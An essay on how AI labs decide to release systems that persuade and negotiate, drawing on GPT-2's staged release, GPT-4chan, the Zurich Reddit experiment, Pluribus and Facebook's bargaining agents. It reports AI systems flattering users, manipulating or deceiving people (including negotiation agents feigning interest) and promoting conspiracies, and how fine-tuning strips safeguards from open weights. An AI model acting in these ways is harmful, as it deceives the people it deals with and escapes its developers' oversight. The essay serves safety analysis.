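# Release decisions for AI systems that can negotiate and persuade

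## What a lab has to decide

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a system and in what form. The developer can keep the system to itself, let people use it over the internet, or publish the files needed to run it so that anyone can have a copy. The choice is partly commercial, but it is also a safety question when the system could help someone do serious harm. Most of the debate so far has concerned biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The same question applies to systems that can persuade, bargain and form alliances, though it is less familiar there.

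Suppose a lab has built an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) to negotiate supply contracts. In trials it gets good prices and argues its side well. It has also learned to bring small buyers together to demand a bulk discount. Hospitals, small firms and people who run investment scams would all like to use it. The lab has to decide which of them can get the agent and how much control to keep over it afterwards.

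### What there is to release

The agent is built around a model, and the model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it learned in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data to suit a task or change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune the bargaining agent on its past contracts, and a fraudster might fine-tune it on transcripts of scams that worked.

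An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" also covers such things as training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

The alternative is hosted access, where the lab keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets their software call the model directly. The lab can then add guardrails, meaning filters that block certain requests or answers and monitors that look for patterns of abuse. These guardrails don't constrain anyone who has the weights. A lab can publish its filters along with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026)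 points out that users can trivially disable them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so this protection remains when the weights are released. However, fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident.

### The range of release forms

A lab has several options between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The table adapts these levels to the lab's choice. Staged release, which widens access in steps with time between them to look for harm, has no row because it is a schedule for moving down the table.

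| Form of release | What the lab can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All use, since all of it is in-house | Everything | Nothing is outside |
| Hosted access through a website | Conversations on its servers | Model, filters and usage limits, at any time | Single accounts or the whole service |
| Hosted access through an API | Requests and account activity, but little of what customers build with the answers | Model, filters and usage limits, at any time | Access keys or the whole service |
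| Gated access to weights | Who applied, and what they choose to report | Only copies not yet handed over | Future approvals, but not reliably the existing copies |
| Open-weight release | Download counts, and modified versions that people post in public | It can publish a new version, which users may ignore | Nothing |
| Fully open release, with training data and code | As for open weights | As for open weights | Nothing, and outsiders can also repeat the training |

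Some steps between the rows matter more than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at the public release of weights. Until then, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, but it can do none of these afterward. A lab that regrets offering its agent through an API can go back to a website the next day, so mistakes among the hosted forms are comparatively easy to correct.

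Under gated access, a lab shares weights, data or code only with applicants it approves. This gives it partial control, but Solaiman warned that researchers share material within their own circles and that the lab cannot see whether an approved user passes the files on. Solaiman still considered gating a useful barrier. A lab can also lose control of weights before it releases them. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

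Some labs let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this can also override the model's safeguards. With a hosted model, however, a lab that discovers the problem can do something about it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The GPT-4o case is especially relevant to the bargaining agent because the problem was in how the model influenced people and was discovered only after release.

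Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a lab can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. An unsure lab therefore has a reason to wait, but waiting withholds the weights from everyone who would have used them well. The permanence is also part of what those users want. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as one benefit that providers cannot alter or discontinue a model that others depend on. Users can also run the model privately and adapt it, and safety researchers can study its internals.

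Publishing a persuasive system has another drawback. A hosted service can mark its output as machine-made, for instance with a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in the text or image), but people who run the model themselves can omit or remove the marks. Tse and colleagues expect this to make large campaigns of persuasion and manipulation cheaper and harder to trace.

Their framework also describes a release that went through the intermediate forms in order. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct, but it shows that a company committed to open weights can still use the intermediate forms first.

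### Persuasion, manipulation, negotiation and coalitions

The lab also needs precise names for what its agent does, since "persuasion" and "manipulation" are often used as synonyms. Researchers at Google DeepMind define persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and succeeds only if the case holds up under the person's scrutiny. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. The paper separates manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and from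 nudging, which alters how the options are laid out.

Negotiation and coalition-building are activities rather than kinds of influence. In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for terms that each prefers to no deal. A coalition is a group that acts together to gain what no member could gain alone.

A rent dispute can illustrate each of these. A landlord's agent persuades when it shows a tenant the building's heating bills and argues that a proposed increase only covers them. The persuasion is rational if the bills are genuine and complete. The agent manipulates if it detects that the tenant is afraid of eviction and keeps bringing it up until the tenant signs. It deceives if it tells the tenant that all the neighbours have signed when none has. It negotiates when it offers a smaller increase in return for a two-year lease. An agent for the tenants builds a coalition when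 it gets twelve households to agree that none will sign alone, so the landlord has to deal with them as a group.

The categories overlap in practice. A coalition builder has to persuade each member to join and then negotiate over how to share the gains. A buyer who pretends to have a better offer elsewhere deliberately creates a false belief, which is deception under the DeepMind definition. Yet many human negotiators regard some bluffing as a normal part of negotiating. A lab has to decide how to classify such moves before it tests for them.

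Definitions of manipulation also differ on borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. That might exclude a shopper who knows a countdown clock is there to rush them but buys in a hurry anyway. The DeepMind definition would include this case, because the clock works by cutting deliberation short. That definition suits a release decision better, since testers can look for the tactic without establishing what the person was aware of.

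If manipulation is defined by its method, an attempt can count as harm even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning. They distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. They measure the two separately, as propensity (how often a system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group). A clumsy agent that constantly invents deadlines has high propensity but perhaps little efficacy. An agent that never manipulates may still be very effective, and someone could use it to argue for something harmful with true statements, which a test for manipulation alone would miss.

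### Why these abilities are hard to judge

Tse and colleagues list large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence and biological threats, among the dangers that can justify suspending a release. Companies more often focus their thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks, partly because of the nature of the abilities themselves.

Much of the difficulty is that ordinary persuasion and negotiation use many of the same skills as fraud. A teacher persuading a class that an intuitive idea about physics is wrong, a mediator bringing a divorcing couple to terms, and a salesperson closing a deal may all need to read what the other person wants, choose the argument that will move them, and answer objections patiently, as a fraudster does. A request for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent is suspicious on its face, but when someone requests a warm, convincing message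 to a hesitant investor, the lab usually cannot tell whether the investment is bogus. This difference is only one of degree, because the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make models valuable also seem to be the ones that make them dangerous, as Zhang notes.

Persuasive ability is also harder to remove. To keep a model from helping with hazardous science, a developer can leave the relevant material out of its training data, so that later fine-tuning has no suppressed knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can build fairly durable safeguards into a model, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering has worked less well against general propensities such as toxicity. It is still unclear whether it can limit dangerous abilities that are intertwined with useful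 ones. Their example is computer security, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Persuasion looks like an even harder case, because arguments, advertisements, sermons, court judgments, novels and business letters all teach it, and a model trained without them would have little general command of language.

Manipulation is also harder to test for than knowledge of weapons. Experts can mark the answers to many questions about weapons. Zhang recounts that before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical troubleshooting in biology and found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, with the leading models within five points of estimated expert performance. An attempt at manipulation, however, succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so Akbulut and colleagues consider automated benchmarks insufficient and run experiments with human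 participants, in which models have changed both beliefs and behaviour. The stakes in these experiments have to be mild, because it would be unethical to defraud volunteers to find out whether a model could. Real harm may also consist of many small losses, none of them striking on its own.

### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

How much a release would add depends on what people can already download. The most capable models are closed, and the best open-weight ones follow within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of progress. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. These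 figures grow daily until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The figures also exclude models that closed labs have built but not released.

The lag differs somewhat on other measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag on its general index at four months in early 2026. On cyber tasks, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The gap therefore depends on the ability, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A lab that wants to know how far open models trail its agent at bargaining or persuasion will have to measure that gap.

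Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names versions of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, and argues that an American ban would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers. These developers can still publish their agents if an American or European lab withholds its own. Much of the argument is therefore about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. To estimate it, a lab compares its candidate with an available reference model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the agent persuades no better than the reference model, publishing it may add little risk. If it is clearly better, withholding the weights may delay public access to that ability by some months, until an open model catches up. AISI describes the gap in cyber abilities as preparation time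 for defenders, who can use it to patch their systems. It is less clear how people should use the time before more persuasive systems reach them. Tse and colleagues suggest teaching the public to spot misinformation, which is likely to take longer than a few months.

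## Staged release and the norms of dual-use research

The best-known early case of staged release was about persuasion and deception, rather than weapons or cyberattacks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It was concerned that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, and it wanted to give the public time to prepare.

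### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters (weights). The larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released the smallest first and the largest nine months later.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
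| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI could watch how people used a small model before deciding whether to release the next one. Meanwhile, researchers could work on defences and the public could learn to trust written text a little less.

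Four research groups got early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied what extremists could do with the models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners also had to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

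A developer that chooses who gets early access to its model has some power over the people examining it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the concern that outside auditors might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access instead of the developer.

### What the partners found

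Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and let it write the rest. A person then picked out the more readable samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In results that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones.

Kreps and McCain then automated the process and had readers score the text for clarity, accuracy and believability. On the combined ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million model to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model.

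That reasoning has a weakness that would apply to any staged release. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published three months earlier. The increase from 6.72 to 6.91 is small, but the increase from 6.07 to 6.91 is more than four times as large. If a lab compares each stage only with the last, small increases can add up to a large one. A lab that stages the release of its bargaining agent should therefore compare each stage with a fixed reference model that was available before the first stage.

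CTEC tested misuse more directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist texts and Marxist-Leninist texts. The four models reproduced the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the ideology, although the white supremacist model's output sometimes attacked Christianity for a few lines before returning to its theme. CTEC measured this by counting distinctive words and grouping the outputs by topic. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

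Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's simple detector, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. The stronger detector released in November reached about 95% on the largest. Even at that accuracy, a detector can raise many false alarms on a real platform, because people write most of the text there. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector errs on 5% of posts of either kind. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 posts by people, so people wrote more than four in five of the flagged posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

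CTEC's results suggest a more practical use for an imperfect detector. CTEC tested the detector built into GROVER, a fake-news generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector missed most of the extremist text written by fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. An analyst who suspects a whole network of accounts can still use it, since even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be good evidence that a machine wrote some of them.

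### Replication, misuse and the case against staging

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them also withheld their models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released the small versions. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its release schedule mainly to give the field a full test case.

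OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but most showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. A few people announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out, and it concluded that there was minimal evidence of planned misuse. However, this method mainly catches amateurs and moderately skilled programmers who talk in public. OpenAI acknowledged that state-backed groups are hard to observe and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

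The decision divided AI researchers from the start. Some critics thought OpenAI was advertising its model by calling it dangerous, and outsiders could not check the claim without the weights. The report partly supports these critics, since it attributes the forum discussion of misuse to press coverage of the announcement. A lab that announces a dangerous ability but withholds the model may still encourage others to build their own.

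Another objection was that withholding a model hinders defence. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced GROVER, argued for releasing large text generators because GROVER was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI replied that release also enables misuse and that detectors can be beaten. It had partly addressed this conflict in May by publishing sample outputs from its largest model, six months before releasing the weights. Researchers could train detectors on these samples, but they could not fine-tune the largest model as an attacker might. This limitation mattered because the accuracy of OpenAI's simple detector fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews.

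Critics also argued that a delay is pointless if others can copy the model. But no public model of the full size existed when OpenAI released its third version in August, so staging delayed public access to one by about half a year. Researchers used that time to produce the studies of credibility and detection, but nobody showed that the public had become more sceptical. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the caution worked, or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, since, according to the report, it was still difficult to produce convincing messages consistently without close human supervision.

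OpenAI concluded in its report that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, as MIT Technology Review noted. Later developers have also staged their releases, including Z.AI with GLM-5.3, but Solaiman observed that there is no standard interval between stages and that serious research on social effects can take months or years. If a lab chooses the interval before it knows what it wants to learn, it may reach the next stage with nothing new to base its decision on.

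### DialoGPT and GPT-4chan

The same month that OpenAI finished its release, Microsoft researchers published *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a conversational model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They released the model and the training pipeline but left out the decoder, the code that forms a reply by picking each word from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Users had to supply their own. The researchers warned that the model might still produce offensive replies, or agree with offensive statements, although they had tried to remove such material from the training data.

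Microsoft had reason to be careful, because in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users had provoked into posting abuse. Leaving out the decoder meant that Microsoft did not release a finished chatbot. But this made little difference to anyone with programming skills, because standard decoders were already public, including the one in OpenAI's code for GPT-2. A lab that withholds a component for safety should ask how long an outsider would need to replace it, which for a decoder may be an afternoon.

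A much more provocative release came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and technology executive, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on about three years of posts from a notoriously racist board on the website 4chan. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to post on the board through bots, without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote around 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

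According to Fortune (2022), people downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cut off access. The company had no system for restricting access to a model, so its engineers hurriedly built a first version that week. By then other people had made copies.

Part of the argument took place on the model's Hugging Face discussion page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. One commenter wanted gated access like that for medical datasets, some of which require applicants to take a course in research ethics. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. This question about marginal risk is reasonable to ask about the weights, since anyone with GPT-J and the posts could have made a similar model. But it doesn't justify the bots, which had deceived people regardless of any risk the weights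 added.

Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and The Gradient recorded the renewed debate that followed. The statement acknowledged that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to so many people signing a letter against one independent researcher. The model also drew some scientific interest because it did better than GPT-3 on a well-known test of truthfulness, though this may have more to do with the test than with 4chan.

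For a lab with a bargaining agent, the origin of GPT-4chan matters more than its offensive output. Kilcher built it from GPT-J, whose developers had no part in his project and no way to stop it. Microsoft could decide how cautiously to present DialoGPT, but a lab that publishes weights lets thousands of strangers decide whether and how to release whatever they build from them.

### Norms from biology and computer security

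People arguing over GPT-2 borrowed from older debates about dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In one precedent from biology, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu in 2011 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a substitute for people. Knowing which mutations made this possible might help health authorities spot a coming pandemic, but it might also help someone start one.

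An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments, but nobody had a workable system for giving those details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reviewed revised papers in 2012 and changed its advice, and both journals published that year. The American government also introduced a policy under which agencies review the research they fund on certain dangerous pathogens. This moved scrutiny to an earlier stage, when reviewers can do more than suppress or permit a finished paper.

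Computer security has a different custom, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first privately tells the company that makes it. The company then has a set time to prepare a fix before the researcher publishes, such as the 90 days in the policy of Google's Project Zero. The deadline puts pressure on the company, and publication lets other people learn from the mistake. The custom works because somebody owns the flawed program and can repair it, and the repair can reach millions of computers at little cost.

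GPT-2's staged release resembled this procedure in involving private partners and delaying publication. But *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security that might not hold in their own field. Publishing a discovery can help both attackers and defenders. Who gains more depends on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway, whether they can use it, whether an adequate defence is possible, and how easily that defence can be distributed. By these criteria, disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders. Disclosing a new flu strain favours them less, because a vaccine takes months to produce and distribute.

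### Can persuasion be patched?

Persuasion seems to be an even worse case. Suppose the bargaining agent has learned that buyers accept poor terms when it mentions a rival offer just before a weekend. The weakness is in the buyers, so no company can fix it with a software update. The lab could warn people, but they would have to hear the warning, remember it at the right moment and recognise the tactic in a new form.

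Recent experiments offer a check on this pessimism. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it changed average belief substantially in both directions. People it had argued into believing the theory even reported more trust in AI than those it had argued out of it.

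However, three defences worked. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost entirely to promote them. The accuracy instruction and the refusals are dependable only on a hosted service, since anyone with the weights can remove them. Correction works regardless of who runs the model, but it has to reach each misled person.

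People are also poor at noticing when they have been misled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Watermarks would therefore be a weak defence even if nobody removed them.

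Changing the channels that carry persuasive messages is more promising. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over coached champion debaters when it was limited to their message length and writing speed. A messaging platform could impose such limits on accounts it suspects of being automated. It could also require new accounts to verify who they are, or watch for many accounts that post from one address, as OpenAI's report on GPT-2 recommended. These measures are closer to a software patch, because a few companies can apply them to millions of users, but they are incomplete. The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the debaters, and software can run many such conversations at once.

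Shevlane and Dafoe's question about independent discovery, by contrast, supports publishing research on persuasion. Fraudsters and salespeople have known about false deadlines and invented rivals for centuries, so they would learn little from a paper describing these tactics. A bank or a consumer agency may learn something useful from it, such as which tactic an AI tends to use and how often it works. Releasing an agent that carries out the tactic well, cheaply and in forty languages would help fraudsters more. For persuasion, the case for publishing findings is thus much stronger than the case for publishing the system that produced them.

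### What a lab publishes beside the weights

Besides a model's weights, a lab can release the training code, the prompts, the conversations used for training, and any reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's answers during training or use. The lab can decide on each of these separately. Meta, for example, set separate terms for the data behind CICERO, its agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy.

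*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, helps show which of these items matter. The researchers had people talk to AI models about British politics and measured how far each conversation moved their opinions. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict which replies would persuade, then used it to choose the best of 12 or 20 replies that a chatbot drafted at each turn. This made a small open-weight Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

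Someone who wanted to copy this could download the Llama model freely, and the researchers published their code and replication materials. They could not share the reward model's weights, because they had made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which does not give customers the weights. A lab that trained its own reward model could choose whether to publish the weights. Publishing them could be riskier than publishing one persuasive chatbot, since a reward model can improve the replies of many other models, including better ones released later.

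The conversation data deserves equal care. In the same study, training models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations added only 0.26 percentage points to their persuasive effect, which could have been chance. The reward model added 2.32 points on average to the comparable open models. A large record of what had and hadn't worked was apparently more useful than examples of successful persuasion.

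When Hackenburg and colleagues published their 2026 study, they released the analysis code, measures computed from the conversations, and 24 example transcripts. They withheld the other transcripts under a policy of AISI, which had funded the work, because the conversations often contained personal data and because transcripts marked with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuasion models. Other researchers can check the statistics, but they cannot read the withheld conversations to see, for instance, whether the AI was manipulative in ways the original team didn't look for.

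Publishing the data would have saved others roughly £158,000 in participants' pay, the estimated cost of a collection as large as the one behind the reward model. The estimate assumes £2.80 a conversation, because participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour and typically talked for 14 minutes. A government or a large company could easily afford this, so withholding the data would not stop them. A small fraud ring would find it much harder, and would also have to recruit the participants and run the experiments.

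Prompts are at the other extreme. The most effective one in the 2025 study told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Anyone might think of trying that, so keeping the prompt secret would have protected nobody, and publishing it let other researchers repeat the test. The bargaining agent's prompts would probably be similar. Its training conversations are more sensitive because they might reveal to a hospital's suppliers the highest price it was willing to pay.

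### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Data can also be contentious because of how researchers obtained it. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. A delta shows that an argument impressed someone at the time, but not that the change of mind lasted.

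The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used a second AI model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quoted the prompt for this task, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

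In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that the question was important and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. They also said that they had checked each comment for harm and that people on the forum were asking for counterarguments anyway. Laboratory studies with willing participants can't show how persuasion works on people who don't know they are in a study. But the moderators pointed out that they often help researchers who ask first, and that these researchers had not asked. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, which would damage the forum.

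The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to oppose publication. It said the project yielded important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

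That position has some merit, because the users had already been deceived, withholding the results would not undo that, and publishing them might have helped other people recognise such campaigns. But if researchers can publish whatever they learn by breaking the rules, the next team has less reason to follow them. Reddit announced that it was sending legal demands to the university and the researchers. The team then decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

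The Zurich team withheld its results because of how it had obtained them, while Hackenburg and colleagues withheld transcripts from consenting participants because of what others might do with them. A lab may face both problems at once. If it trained its bargaining agent on customers' negotiations without their permission, publishing the weights would spread something made from those negotiations that the lab could not take back if the customers objected. Even a short draft is hard to withdraw. The Zurich researchers had shared their preliminary findings through Google Drive, and when public access to the file ended, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had already downloaded.

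## What followed the release of game-playing and negotiating agents

Programs that beat people at games are much older than AI negotiators, and their makers have released them on terms that vary widely. Anyone can download one of the strongest chess programs for free. The makers of Pluribus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2019, refused to publish its code. Facebook, now Meta, also released two agents that negotiate. The second, CICERO, is the closest precedent for the bargaining agent because it played a game in which people need allies to make progress.

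### Open chess engines and a closed poker program

The free chess engine Stockfish plays better than the world champion, even on a phone, which has made cheating easy. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted consulting a phone in a toilet during a tournament. Chess websites regularly close accounts that they suspect of using engines. But engines have also made people better at chess. Business Insider credited them in 2019 with helping to produce prodigies such as Magnus Carlsen, who grew up playing against them.

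Go has a similar history, although DeepMind never released AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind did publish a description of a successor, which volunteers used to build an open program called Leela Zero. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) later rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AI overtook people, as professionals tried more new moves. In 2020 the Korean Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online match.

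Open engines also help catch cheats, because an investigator can run the same engine on a suspicious game and count how often the player chose the engine's top moves. No comparable check exists for conversation, because a bargaining agent can word the same offer in many ways.

Noam Brown, then at Facebook, and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Players cannot see each other's cards, so they have to bluff and guess when others are bluffing. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. It then played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). The standard error was 2.5, so the test gave good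 evidence that Pluribus was ahead but only a rough estimate of its lead.

Facebook AI (2019) calculated that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour at a dollar a chip. Training it had cost less than $150 in computing, and Brown thought that similar software could run on an iPhone with little loss of skill. Brown and Sandholm concluded that releasing the code would do more harm than good because people play poker for money. They instead published pseudocode, which explains each step of the program but does not run. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported their concern that releasing the code would spread unbeatable bots and disrupt online poker.

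Brown told Business Insider that the effect on the poker community was part of the reason for withholding Pluribus's code. There were also commercial interests, since two companies founded by Sandholm held exclusive licences to the underlying technology, and one of them worked on defence and intelligence. The stated reason was still a good one, but a lab that withholds a system for safety while selling its underlying technology should expect some scepticism.

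Poker bots spread even though the code was withheld. Card Player describes black-market descendants of programs that universities developed, and well-known professionals have been banned for using software during play. In September 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* described the problem as a threat to the whole online game. Withholding the code may have delayed these bots, or their makers may have needed only the pseudocode and earlier research. Either way, poker sites had to build defences, and some now compare the questions players put to poker software with the hands they were playing at the time.

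### Facebook's bargaining agents

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published "Deal or No Deal?", a paper about agents that haggled in ordinary English. Two players had to agree how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each had private point values for the items, and neither scored anything without a deal. The researchers trained a model to imitate 5,808 such conversations between people, then had it bargain with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

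Some agents learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Suppose an agent wants only the two hats, while its partner mainly wants the book but would also like a hat. If the agent demands the hats and the book, then gives up the book, the partner may give up both hats in return. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which the researchers called deception.

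Facebook released the code and the conversations. The agents' language had drifted away from English when both copies were learning at once, because nothing rewarded them for remaining intelligible. The researchers solved this by holding one copy fixed, but several outlets reported that Facebook had shut down bots that invented a secret code. The press took less interest in the agents' feigned concessions than in their language.

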